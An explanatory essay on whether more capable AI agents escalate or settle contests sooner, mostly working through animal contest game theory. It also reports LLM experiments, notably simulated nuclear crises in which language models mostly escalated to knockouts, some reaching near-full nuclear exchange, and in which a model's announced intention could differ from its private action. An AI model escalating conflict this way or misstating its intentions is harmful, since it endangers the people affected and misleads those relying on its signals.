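# Does greater capability make AI agents escalate or settle contests sooner?

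## What counts as escalating, settling and being more capable?

A contest is an interaction in which two or more agents want a resource that they cannot all have in full. For example, two foxes may both want the whole of a dead hare. Fighting for it uses energy and risks serious injury, and either fox can end the contest by leaving. Biologists have modelled contests mathematically since the early 1970s, and strategists describe crises between states in similar terms. More recently, researchers have put large language models (LLMs, AI systems trained on text) into contests as bargainers or as leaders of imaginary countries. The question is whether more capable foxes would fight harder over the hare or find out sooner which of them should leave.

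The question is too vague to answer as it stands, because "escalate" and "more capable" can each mean several things.

### How high, how long, and how it ends

Escalation is a move to a more harmful or dangerous level of conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, adds that the increase in intensity or scope must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Damage alone is therefore a poor guide. The first American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did more harm than any later air raid, yet leaders on both sides saw the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as the start of a new phase. Escalation can also happen gradually, as when the American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping grew from almost nothing until it had ruined Japan's economy, without any single step standing out.

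Escalation is usually pictured as a ladder, an image from *On Escalation* (1965) by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. His ladder has 44 rungs, from a disagreement between states to all-out nuclear war, and the opponents face a choice at every rung. Kahn meant it as an aid to thought, not as a script for every crisis.

How high a conflict climbs is a separate matter from how long it lasts, and both are separate from how it ends. A settlement is an ending in which one side gives way, or the two agree, before either is disabled. The alternative is a knockout. Suppose that two fishing crews claim the same bay, and that their quarrel could run in any of these ways:

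| Course of the quarrel | Highest point | Length | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crews block each other's nets until one tires of it | Obstruction | 30 days | Concession |
| The crews cut each other's nets, then divide the bay by weekdays | Damage to gear | 7 days | Agreement |
| One crew rams and sinks the other's boat | Attack on a boat | 2 days | Knockout |

The quarrel that led to the sinking ended on the second day because it escalated, leaving a crew with no boat and unable to carry on. Judged by length alone, it would be the mildest of these. A short contest is a sign of restraint only if the peak was low and somebody gave way or struck a deal.

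The same trap exists in real data. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between LLMs, using a 30-option version of Kahn's ladder, and reported peak, length and ending separately. Games with a deadline averaged 11.1 turns, against 21.6 for games without one. Over the same change of conditions the median peak of one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, went from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 means a full nuclear exchange. Part of the shortening is automatic, since a deadline cuts games off. Even so, 11 of the 12 deadline games and 8 of the 9 open-ended ones finished in a knockout, so the shorter games were not games in which somebody conceded earlier. (Payne's text puts the overall share of knockouts at 86 per cent; these counts come to 90.)

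Peaceful bargaining can also run long and still end in agreement, so a series of rejected offers counts as slower settlement rather than escalation. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a game-theoretic benchmark of 1.25. Before any discount for delay, they realised 95.4 per cent of the available gains, and the strongest tier of models realised more than the weakest (98.9 per cent against 91.0).

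*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "conflict" even more broadly. When agents' interests partly clash, it applies the word to any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. By that definition, two crews that fish a bay empty are in conflict even if they never threaten each other. A finding about conflict in this sense may therefore have no bearing on escalation.

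### What "more capable" can mean

The most obvious part of capability is fighting ability, which is how likely an agent is to win an all-out fight. Biologists call it resource-holding potential, or RHP. Geoff Parker, who coined the term, explains in his foreword to Hardy and Briffa's *Animal Contests* (2013) that he avoided "fighting ability" because holding on to a resource depends on factors including condition, size, weaponry, position and experience. Resolve is separate from fighting ability and is how much an agent will give up or risk to win. A starving fox may have more resolve than a stronger fox that has recently eaten.

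A capable agent can misjudge its own capability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compared LLMs' estimates of their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks with their actual results. Every model overestimated its performance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could do, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve from one version to the next. In another experiment, the models could accept or decline contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Their choices made sense given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. An agent that decided whether to fight in the same way would fight too often. The comparison is limited because programming tasks have no opponent, and labs have since replaced the newest models in the study (GPT 5.1 and Claude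 Sonnet 4.5).

Judging the rival is a further ability, and an agent can have it without using it well. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which LLM agents haggled over a car with ten negotiable terms. One side, both or neither received a ranked summary of what the other side cared about. The informed agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the summary accurately and early. Yet giving it only to the seller improved the buyer's result and worsened the seller's, as the seller mostly used the knowledge to be accommodating. The experiments used two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, and stronger ones may well turn such knowledge into an advantage more reliably. Still, understanding a rival and benefiting from that understanding are different skills, and researchers testing "judgement" have to specify which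 one they are measuring.

Foresight differs from both. It concerns what the rival will do next and where several moves will lead, whereas judgement concerns what the rival is like. Skill at signalling, honest or not, is another separate ability. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, define bluff as a physical feature, such as a mane or crest, that raises an animal's apparent fighting ability without raising its real ability. One agent's skill at bluffing makes the other's judgement worse, so a general improvement in "social skill" could leave rivals knowing each other better or less well. Payne's design separates several of these abilities. Each turn, a model rated its own forecasting, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

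Speed matters because it leaves less time to reconsider. *Dangerous Thresholds* argues that weapons technology allowing a force to fight faster, at longer range and more lethally also lets it cross escalation thresholds faster. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict, but that they might also find compromises or monitor agreements.

The last kind of capability is the power to make binding deals. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists commitment as one of four ingredients of cooperation, along with understanding, communication and institutions, because an agent that cannot commit will be tempted to break its word. It also warns that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones. Commitment is a clear example, since any device that binds an agent to a promise can also bind it to a threat.

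Experiments often reduce all of these qualities to one number. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers, and by how much text the model could use for reasoning. This is practical, and probably unavoidable in a study of more than 30 models. But if a higher-rated model settles sooner, we can't tell from its rating whether the cause was better judgement, better foresight or a more easygoing manner.

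### Everyone's level, or the gap between rivals

Capability level means how able the agents in a contest are overall, and the capability gap is how much more able one is than the other. If both fishing crews buy faster boats, the level rises and the gap stays the same. If only one crew does, the level and the gap both change, so it is hard to tell whether a worse quarrel came from the faster boat or from the inequality.

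Good experiments therefore vary the level of capability and the gap between agents separately. Self-play, a game between two copies of the same model, keeps the gap at zero while the experimenter changes the level. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares pairs from the same tier with pairs from different tiers. Zhang and colleagues found that more capability increased the total gains that agents achieved together, but where there was a gap, it also increased what stronger agents took from weaker ones.

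### Contests between equals

Parker recalls in his foreword that before the 1970s, most students of animal behaviour explained restraint in fighting as good for the species. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price replaced that idea with a test at the level of the individual, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). An ESS is a strategy that no rare alternative can beat once everyone uses it. The mathematics is simplest when the contestants are equally capable.

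Write E(I, J) for the payoff to an agent that plays I against one that plays J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that the newcomer does worse against the established population; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that the newcomer does equally well against the population but worse when it meets its own kind.

In biology, the payoffs are changes in the expected number of offspring. The definition works with any payoff, as long as a process such as natural selection, learning or imitation makes successful strategies more common.

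The standard application is the Hawk-Dove game. Two equal rivals meet over a prize worth V. Each either escalates, and keeps fighting until it is injured or the other retreats, or displays, and retreats if the other escalates. Injury costs D. The table gives the payoff to the agent on the left:

| | Rival escalates | Rival displays |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalate** | (V − D)/2 | V |
| **Display** | 0 | V/2 |

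When two escalators meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured. Two displayers settle without harm to either, and each wins half the time.

Suppose first that V is smaller than D. A population of pure displayers is open to invasion, because a lone escalator wins every meeting. A population of pure escalators is open too, because (V − D)/2 is negative and a displayer at least gets zero. Stability requires a mixture in which both choices pay the same. If rivals escalate with probability P, that means

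P(V − D)/2 + (1 − P)V = (1 − P)V/2,

and the solution is P = V/D. Any mixture now does equally well against this population, so the second condition decides. An agent that escalates with some other probability P′ earns less against its own kind than the established strategy earns against it, by D(P − P′)²/2, which is always positive. Hence V/D is an ESS. If V is larger than D, the prize outweighs the injury and the stable chance of escalating is 1.

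With V = 1 and D = 2, each agent escalates half the time. A quarter of meetings become fights, in half of them one agent escalates and the other backs off, and in the remaining quarter both display. If both rivals become more dangerous, so that D rises to 4, their level of capability rises with no gap between them. Each then escalates a quarter of the time. Even in this simplest model, fights become rarer, at one meeting in sixteen, but each injury does twice as much harm. The average loss per meeting still falls, from 0.5 to 0.25.

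Hawk-Dove has no clock. The war of attrition has nothing else. Two equal rivals display at each other, nobody can be injured, and the prize goes to whoever stays longer. Both pay for the time until the first one leaves. No fixed staying time is stable, since an agent that waits a moment longer than everyone else wins every time, and once the fixed time is long enough it pays to leave at once. The ESS is to be unpredictable. If x is the cost an agent will bear before it quits, the stable distribution is

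p(x) = (1/V) exp(−x/V).

An agent following this rule has the same chance of quitting in the next moment however long it has already waited. Half of such agents quit before the cost reaches 0.69V, and about one in seven continue until it exceeds twice the value of the prize.

A contest that never escalates can waste more than one that sometimes turns violent. Every war of attrition ends in a concession without escalating, yet the two rivals together waste V on average, the entire value of the prize. The Hawk-Dove players with D = 2 lose only half of that to injuries.

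Maynard Smith and Parker also analysed a contest with something like a ladder in it, the "graduated risk" game. Each agent picks in advance the highest level to which it will climb. The contest rises to the lower of the two chosen levels, and if nobody has suffered an injury by then, the agent willing to go further wins. Let x be the chance that both are still unhurt at an agent's chosen level, and let a = D/V. When a is greater than 1, the stable distribution is

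p(x) = ((a − 1)/2) x^((a − 3)/2).

Agents choose lower levels on average when injuries are more severe, much as in Hawk-Dove. But the formula implies an injury in V/D of all contests. For D = 2 that is one in two, double the Hawk-Dove rate, and the expected losses again equal the full value of the prize. Injuries are rarer in Hawk-Dove because two agents that both display can divide the wins between them without loss. In the other two games, equal rivals have no way to decide who yields without large losses, though a visible difference in strength could provide one.

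## Why should judging a rival accurately shorten a fight?

Real rivals are seldom equal, and the first mathematical models of contests left this out. For his doctorate, Parker had watched male dung flies fight over females. Usually one male was visibly larger or already held the female. He was drafting a theory built on such differences when Maynard Smith and Price published their own theory of contests, as Grodwohl and Parker (2023) recall in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*. Parker thought animals fought to assess each other, learning how strong the rival was and how much it valued the prize, and so how long it made sense to go on.

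If fighting is a way to find out who is stronger, agents who can already tell have less need to fight, which is why good judges are predicted to settle sooner. How much less they fight depends on what they know, so it is easiest to start with agents who know very little and then give them more information.

### Knowing only one's own strength

In the basic Hawk-Dove game, an animal knows neither its own fighting ability nor its rival's. In *If animals know their own fighting ability...*, McNamara and Houston (2005) let each animal know its own ability but not its rival's. Natural selection then leads to a critical level of ability above which animals escalate and below which they display. They showed that fights, meaning meetings in which both animals escalate, are rarer than in the basic game.

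A special case gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the stronger agent always wins a fight. Real fights are less certain than this, so the numbers are only an illustration. Call the critical level c. An agent whose ability is exactly c meets a rival who displays with probability c, and one who escalates with probability 1 − c. Every rival who escalates is stronger than it is. Its expected payoffs are therefore

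- cV − (1 − c)D if it escalates, and
- cV/2 if it displays.

At the critical level the two must be equal, which gives c = 2D/(2D + V). The remaining share of agents, V/(2D + V), escalates. Agents above c do better by escalating because they would also beat some of the rivals who fight back. Agents below c gain nothing by escalating, since any rival who fought back would beat them.

With V = 1 and D = 2, only the strongest fifth of agents escalate, whereas agents in the standard game escalate half the time. A fight requires both agents to escalate, so fights fall from 25 per cent of meetings to 4 per cent, and the average loss per meeting falls from 0.5 to 0.08.

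The effect is this large because only strong rivals fight back. An agent of average ability would beat half the population, and if it knew only that, it might think a fight worth the risk. But the half it could beat never fights, so it would lose to any rival that fights back. The same logic applies when the prize is large. When V = D, every meeting in the standard game is a fight, but if the agents know their own ability, only a third escalate and one meeting in nine is a fight.

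All of this requires agents to know their own ability accurately. If each agent in the example overestimated its ability by a tenth of the scale and still used the critical level of 0.8, the top 30 per cent would escalate, and fights would more than double, to 9 per cent. The language models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident about programming tasks, and they would make this kind of mistake if they judged contests the same way.

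Agents that know only their own strength still settle contests rather crudely. In 64 per cent of meetings both agents display and the prize goes to one of them at random, so the weaker agent gets it in 32 per cent of all meetings. The strongest agents still fight each other, although one of the two would have left if it had known how strong its rival was.

### Knowing the rival's strength as well

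Maynard Smith and Parker took up the case in which both agents know which of them is stronger. One is large and the other small, and the large one wins a fight with probability x, which is more than half. If the large agent is going to escalate, the small one can expect (1 − x)V − xD from fighting back, and zero from leaving. It should therefore leave whenever

D/V > (1 − x)/x.

If x is three quarters, the right-hand side is a third, and the small agent gives way unless the prize is worth more than three times the injury. With V = 1 and D = 2, it gives way no matter how small its rival's advantage is, so the large agent takes the prize without a fight. Both agents escalate only when the prize is worth so much that the inequality fails, and then they escalate every time, no matter how well informed they are.

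Maynard Smith and Parker also proved that no mixed strategy is stable in this game. Equal rivals have to be unpredictable, because an opponent could exploit any fixed habit. Once both rivals can see a difference between them, each can keep to a fixed role.

In the war of attrition, judging a rival accurately prevents even greater losses. Two equal rivals together lose as much by waiting as the prize is worth. If they can tell their roles apart, a stable arrangement is that one is prepared to wait longer than the prize is worth and the other, knowing this, leaves at once. Neither then loses anything by waiting, so knowledge makes the contest shorter as well as less dangerous.

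Maynard Smith showed in 1974 that an arbitrary difference between rivals, such as who arrived first, could also settle a contest, even if it had no effect on who would win a fight. For example, one fishing crew might leave a bay to another because the other was there already. According to Grodwohl and Parker, Parker accepts the proof for Hawk-Dove games but thinks such rules are unlikely, based on his experience as a naturalist. He also thinks that he and Dan Rubenstein ruled them out for wars of attrition in which the agents can judge the payoffs accurately.

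If injury is serious and size is a poor guide to who will win, a population can even settle on the rule that the larger agent gives way. With V = 1 and D = 2, this "paradoxical" rule is stable if the larger agent would win less than two thirds of fights. Its followers never fight each other, and a large agent that broke the rule would run a real risk of injury. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that the rule would evolve in nature. Still, a lack of fighting is not, by itself, evidence of good judgement, because the agents may only be following a convention.

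Assessing a rival before deciding whether to escalate can also put an agent at a disadvantage. *Game theory elucidates how competitive dynamics mediate animal social networks* models some agents that always escalate, some that never do, and others that first assess the opponent's fighting ability. While an assessor is deciding, a rival that doesn't assess can start using the resource. Two assessors don't have this disadvantage against each other, because neither can start before the other.

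Maynard Smith and Parker modelled unreliable judgement using agents of two sizes, equally common, because they could not analyse a population with every gradation of size and error. In their main example, a large agent always beats a small one. An agent does not know its own size, but it judges whether its rival is smaller, equal or larger. This judgement is right two times out of three, and an agent never mistakes a larger rival for a smaller one or the reverse.

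Under the stable strategy, an agent escalates if the rival seems smaller and displays if the rival seems larger, for any ratio of injury to prize (a = D/V) between about 0.2 and 18. Within that range, only the response to a rival that seems equal depends on a. The agent always escalates against such a rival if a is below 1, never does if a is above 8/3, and escalates with probability (8 − 3a)/(5a) in between.

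With V = 1 and D = 2, that probability is one in five. The strategy determines how often the agents fight, and the table compares this frequency with what it would be if their impressions were uninformative or perfectly accurate.

| Agents' impressions of relative size | Fights when sizes differ | Fights when sizes are equal | Fights in all meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 25% | 25% | 25% |
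| Right two times in three | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| Always right | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |

Even a rough impression of a rival's size prevents most fighting. At two-thirds accuracy, the remaining fights happen because a small agent mistakes a large one for an equal and risks fighting it. When the agents differ in size, perfect judgement prevents these fights too.

When the agents are equal in size, however, perfect judgement makes fights more likely. Two agents who are certain that they are equal play the ordinary Hawk-Dove game, and each escalates half the time. If they are unsure, each is more cautious because the other might be larger. Sometimes one also wrongly thinks it is the smaller and leaves, which benefits both because it breaks a tie that accurate judgement could not.

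This result counts against any claim that better judgement always means less fighting. But much of the effect arises because the model has only two sizes of agent, which makes half of all meetings exact ties. If strength varied continuously, exact ties would almost never occur, and with these stakes perfectly informed rivals would hardly ever fight. A safer prediction is that accurate judgement prevents fights between agents who differ in strength.

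Maynard Smith and Parker were careful to separate errors in judging size from uncertainty about what size is worth in a fight. They repeated the example with large agents winning only two thirds of fights against small ones, and it made surprisingly little difference to the common-sense strategy. Agents can settle a contest by a difference that they see clearly, even if it predicts the winner badly. A difference that predicts well but is hard to see is less useful, and leads to more escalation. (In the second version of the example, the paradoxical rule also became possible.)

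### Finding out by fighting

Sometimes rivals can find out who is stronger only by starting to fight. Maynard Smith and Parker imagined two rams butting heads for up to five rounds. The stronger ram has the same probability of winning every round. The loser of the first round is penalized 1 point, and the penalty doubles each round, to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The prize is worth 10 points. At the start, neither ram knows whether it is the stronger one, but both know how one-sided the match will be. To keep the calculation manageable, Maynard Smith and Parker assumed that a ram considers only the latest round when deciding whether to go on.

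| Chance that the stronger ram wins each round | When a ram leaves |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | After losing round 1 (28% of rams) or round 4 (72%) |
| 0.6 | After losing round 1 (14%), round 2 (17%) or round 4 (69%) |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | After losing round 3 |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | After losing round 2 |
| 0.95 to 1 | After losing round 1 |

When the stronger ram is certain to win every round, the weaker one knows after one loss that it will lose the rest. When each ram has a one-half chance of winning a round, they are equally strong, and losing a round doesn't help a ram predict the next one. Most rams in that case keep fighting until the fourth round. A ram that had lost all four would have given up 15 units for a chance at a prize of 10.

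Parker and Rubenstein reached similar conclusions in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981). They found that much depends on how fast the contestants gain information relative to how fast they run up costs. Natural selection favours short contests when costs are high relative to the prize, when a round reveals a lot about fighting ability, and when the gap in ability is large.

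The best-known model of this process is the sequential assessment game, which Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published in 1983. In their model, a fight is a series of bouts, and each bout gives each contestant a rough reading of their relative strength. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, liken this to estimating an average in statistics. A single reading may be badly wrong, but errors in different directions tend to cancel out, so the average of many readings is more reliable.

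The contestant gives up when its running estimate falls below a threshold. If it leaves after several bouts, it gains nothing and incurs no further costs. The costs it has already incurred don't affect the decision, because it can't recover them either way. If it stays, its expected gain is V multiplied by the chance that the rival gives up first, minus the expected cost of all the bouts until one contestant leaves. Its chance of winning falls as its running estimate worsens, and the threshold is the estimate at which the expected gain from staying reaches zero.

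Finding the right threshold for giving up is complicated because the chance that the rival gives up depends on the rival's own threshold. The solution is a threshold that is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), and it changes during the fight. After one bout, the estimate is so unreliable that only a very unfavourable one justifies leaving, but after many bouts a mildly unfavourable average is enough.

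A bigger prize makes staying more valuable, whatever the contestant's estimate of its chances, so it waits for worse news before leaving and fights get longer. A higher cost per bout makes fights shorter. Franz, van der Post and colleagues (2011), in *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, found the effect of the prize in simulations. Their contestants kept a running total of the evidence that they were the weaker one, and gave up when the total passed an inherited threshold. The thresholds evolved over 5,000 generations, in 1,000 groups of ten, with prizes worth from 1 to 10. Among contestants that had evolved to form stable dominance relationships, larger prizes led to higher thresholds and longer fights. The higher thresholds also made the stronger contestant more likely to win. A contestant that gives up early avoids the cost of more bouts, but it more often gives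 up to a rival it could have beaten.

A simplified rule shows how accuracy enters. Let θ be the true gap in strength, and let σ be the typical error in one bout's reading. The average of n readings has a typical error of σ/√n. Suppose that the weaker contestant leaves once it is confident that the gap is real, meaning once θ is z times as large as the typical error of its average. Setting θ = zσ/√n and solving for n gives the approximate length of the fight:

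n ≈ (zσ/θ)².

The square matters. A contestant that makes errors half as large needs only a quarter of the bouts to reach the same confidence.

| Error per bout (σ) | Gap in strength (θ) | Confidence required (z) | Bouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Halving the error from 2 to 1 cuts the fight from 16 bouts to 4, but also halving the gap between the rivals brings it back to 16. An experiment that made agents better at judging each other and also matched them more evenly might therefore show no change in how long they fight.

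The rule is much cruder than the sequential assessment game. It treats the required confidence as fixed, whereas in the full model the giving-up line depends on the prize, the cost of a bout and the size of the error. Contestants whose bouts were more informative might choose to be surer before they left, which would offset part of the reduction in fight length. The fourfold reduction is best read as an indication of how strongly accuracy can matter, not a forecast for any real contest.

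### Comparing strengths or counting costs

In the sequential assessment game, agents use mutual assessment, in which each decides when to quit by comparing its own fighting ability with its rival's. Under self-assessment, an agent considers only its own state and losses, and quits when it reaches its limit on time, energy or injury. The stronger agent usually wins here too, because its limit is higher or it tires more slowly.

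To leave a losing fight before reaching its own limit, an agent needs information about its opponent. Suppose that one fishing crew can hold out for 10 days in a blockade and its rival can hold out for 30. Under self-assessment, the weaker crew stays for all 10 days and then leaves, just as it would if its rival could hold out for only 11. Under mutual assessment, it might see after a day or two that it has no hope against the 30-day crew, though it would still need a long time to be sure about an 11-day crew. Briffa and Elwood (2009), in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests*, note that staying to one's limit can be extremely wasteful for an agent that was going to lose anyway.

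Pure self-assessment predicts that the length of a contest depends on the loser's strength, while mutual assessment predicts that it depends on the gap in strength between the rivals, with near-equals fighting longest. Biologists have found the two rules hard to tell apart in real animals. Briffa and Elwood suggest that an animal may rely on self-assessment, even though it would benefit from comparing strengths, because it lacks the cognitive abilities to judge a rival.

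Haluts and colleagues (2022) reached the same predictions with a very different model, in which contestants move like physical particles that attract and repel each other. The attraction represents a contestant's motivation to escalate, and the repulsion represents how intimidating it finds its rival. The model reproduces the trends in contest length expected from self-assessment when these forces depend only on the contestant's own strength, and those expected from mutual assessment when they depend on both contestants' strengths. Because the modellers built in the comparison, the result isn't independent evidence that animals compare strengths. But it does suggest that an agent doesn't need to do statistics to behave as predicted, and that reacting more timidly to a more imposing rival may be enough.

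So far the readings have all come from one kind of bout, and accuracy has affected only the length of the fight. A later version of the sequential assessment game has several kinds of behaviour, and here accuracy also affects how far the contest escalates. Leimar and McNamara describe such contests as divided into phases. The contestants begin with displays that take little effort or risk but reveal little. They move on to more informative behaviour, at greater effort or risk, only if the displays haven't settled the contest, which happens mostly when the two are close in strength. Red deer stags, for example, roar at each other first, then walk side by side, and only then lock antlers.

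In a contest of this kind, rivals escalate when they still can't tell who is stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous phase began after the tenth bout. Contestants who needed 16 bouts would reach it, while those who needed 4 would not. Judging well should therefore make fights less dangerous as well as shorter, but these are separate predictions. The prediction about danger holds only if the early, harmless stages reveal something about who is stronger, because otherwise even good judges would need an all-out fight to find out.

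The sequential assessment game assumes that contestants learn about their difference in strength from each bout, but in many real contests an animal may learn mainly about its own condition or mainly about its rival's. Leimar and McNamara say that game theorists have not yet explored this. They also question the assumption that animals start with correct beliefs about how strength varies in the population and update them perfectly. In a complicated world, real animals probably use simpler rules that work well enough. Such rules may still shorten fights, but they don't guarantee that an animal will stop at the best moment.

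### Meeting the same rival again

Neighbours and group members compete with each other repeatedly, so what they learn in one contest can be useful in the next. *Dominance, sharing, and assessment in an iterated Hawk–Dove game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2020) models two animals that play Hawk-Dove repeatedly for a prize worth 1 each time. One animal is more likely to win a fight. Fighting harms both animals, usually the loser more. Each animal can share, fight or give way depending on what happened before.

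Hall and colleagues first gave the animals perfect knowledge of their chances. Whether the weaker animal can expect to gain from a single fight then depends on how much fighting reduces each side's payoff. If fighting takes 0.1 from the winner's payoff and 0.6 from the loser's, the weaker animal needs a chance of winning above 40 per cent. If the loser's reduction is 1.2, the weaker animal would need 57 per cent, which is impossible for it. If the loser's reduction is only 0.2, 18 per cent is enough, and even a much weaker animal may fight. Over many simulated rounds, sharing was stable only if fighting reduced payoffs slightly and the animals were of similar strength. In most other conditions, the stable result was a dominance relationship, in which one animal takes the prize and the other lets it.

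Hall and colleagues then ran tournaments between strategies in which the animals could learn their chances of winning only by fighting. The most successful strategies began with a limited period of fighting, in which the animals assessed each other, followed by a stable relationship in which they avoided fights. The length of the assessment period depended on how damaging fights were and on the difference in strength between the animals.

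Early fights can prevent later ones by showing two neighbours which of them is stronger. Suppose that this takes four fights and that the pair meets 200 times in all. They fight in 2 per cent of their meetings, while a pair playing the ordinary Hawk-Dove game with V = 1 and D = 2 would fight about 50 times. Over a long relationship, even quite a harmful test of strength can be worthwhile, and the animals may rationally fight harder at the start than they would if they were never going to meet again. An observer who watched only the first few meetings could easily mistake them for a quarrelsome pair.

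The assessment does not have to be very good. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* describes earlier simulations by Kura and colleagues in which a little information about an opponent's estimated strength was enough for whole groups to form a clear ranking after relatively few fights.

The value of the prize matters here, as it does within a single fight. In the simulations of Franz and colleagues, contestants competing for larger prizes fought several times and accepted a subordinate position only if they lost consistently. For small prizes, some populations evolved to take turns instead, with the winner of one contest letting the other have the next prize. When these animals did fight, the fights were short and taught them little about who was stronger, which they didn't need to know because each got half the prizes anyway.

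In Hall and colleagues' model, the animals' strengths never change, so a pair that has worked out its ranking can always rely on it. If one animal grew stronger while the other aged, the old result would gradually become less reliable. The subordinate would then have a reason to test its rival again, and the fights would resume.

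## When does better judgement fail to shorten a fight?

Better judgement shortens a fight if nothing else about the contest changes. But an advance that makes agents better judges may also change how strong they are, how much they lose by fighting and how well they deceive each other. Contest theory has several cases where such changes cancel the benefit, and a few where accurate judgement itself causes fights.

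### Rivals who become more alike

By the rough rule for the length of a fight, agents with better judgement fight for longer if the gap in strength between them shrinks by a larger proportion than their errors. If an advance halves both the errors and the gap, the length stays the same. If it halves the errors but cuts the gap to a quarter, a fight of 16 bouts becomes one of 64. Halving the gap without improving the agents' judgement has the same effect.

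Better judgement could easily fail to shorten a fight where everyone buys from the same suppliers. If two fishing crews get the same new boat and the same new radar, they can see each other more clearly than before, but the difference between them is also smaller.

Longer fights need not mean more fighting overall, because agents may avoid a fight they expect to be long. *Social Eavesdropping* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007) analyses a Hawk-Dove game in which each agent knows only its own strength and the stronger always wins. Fighting harms both agents, and the harm is greater the more evenly matched they are. Suppose strength is spread evenly, and the harm to each fighter falls steadily from the full value of the prize, when the two are equal, to nothing when they are as different as possible. The paper's equation then implies that the strongest 38 per cent escalate, so 15 per cent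 of meetings become fights. If all the agents become nearly identical in strength, each fight does the maximum harm, but only 33 per cent escalate and fights fall to 11 per cent of meetings. The average harm per meeting drops slightly, from 0.25 of the prize's value to 0.22.

### Cheap fights and large prizes

Armour, repair and remote control all make fighting less harmful to the fighter. In the basic Hawk-Dove game, each agent escalates with probability V/D, where V is the value of the prize and D is the harm from injury. Reducing D therefore makes an agent more likely to escalate, just as increasing V does. The results below fix the prize at 1.

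| Cost of injury (D) | Chance that an agent escalates | Meetings that become fights | Average loss per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 6% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |

Each time the harm per injury halves, the total harm doubles, until every meeting leads to a fight. Safer fighting reduces the total harm only after that point.

Agents who can see which of them is stronger still avoid fights at lower values of D. If the stronger would win three fights in four, Maynard Smith and Parker's condition has the weaker one give way as long as D is more than a third of V. At D = 0.5, agents who know nothing about each other always fight, while well-informed agents never do. At D = 0.3, well-informed agents always fight too, because the weaker one knows that a one-in-four chance of winning is worth the risk. If the gap in strength were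 wider, so that the stronger won nine fights in ten, the weaker would give way until D fell below a ninth of V.

### Nothing to lose

An agent that fights risks its future. In *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), Enquist and Leimar added death to their sequential assessment game, so that a fight ends when one contestant gives up or dies. They found that much depends on how the value of the prize compares with the value of the future.

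For example, suppose that losing a fight means death. Let V be the value of the prize, and F the value an agent can expect from the rest of its life if it walks away. The agent does better to fight if its chance of winning is above F/(F + V). If its future is worth nine times the prize, it should fight only when its chance of winning is above 90 per cent. If its future is worth a ninth of the prize, a chance of just over 10 per cent is enough, so it can be right to attack even when it judges its rival perfectly and knows that it will probably die.

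An agent can have poor prospects because its rivals settle their contests so reliably. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, considers animals that need a territory to breed, where territories last a long time and are rarely vacant. If every intruder respects ownership, an animal without a territory will almost certainly never breed. Fighting and losing can't leave it much worse off, so it fights. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It undermines any rule that leaves some individuals permanently on the losing side. Deciding contests by adult size can do this, because the smallest adult always loses. A rule that favours older animals is less vulnerable, because young animals will benefit from it later if they survive.

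Better judgement may not prevent fights. When agents know only their own strength, the weaker one sometimes gets the prize by luck. Perfect judgement removes those lucky wins, and with them the weakest agents' reason for avoiding a fight. This argument applies only where the contest decides nearly everything for the agents. It does not apply to speckled wood butterflies, which occupy patches of sunlight that soon disappear, because a butterfly without a patch can expect to find another. A fishing crew with a second bay to go to is in a similar position.

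Grafen also describes how serious fighting could escape notice. An intruder may test many owners, leave each time, and then return to fight the weakest one in earnest. An observer would record many peaceful settlements and a single fight, even though that fight decided who got a territory.

### An audience

Agents can also judge a rival by watching it fight another agent. Rufus Johnstone modelled this in 2001 by adding eavesdroppers to the Hawk-Dove game. An eavesdropper displays against an opponent that won its last encounter and escalates against one that lost.

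Eavesdropping works very well at first. If V = 1 and D = 2, and half the agents in a population always escalate while the other half always display, three quarters of recent winners are escalators and three quarters of recent losers are displayers. A single eavesdropper in this population would average 0.375 per meeting, while everyone else averages 0.25.

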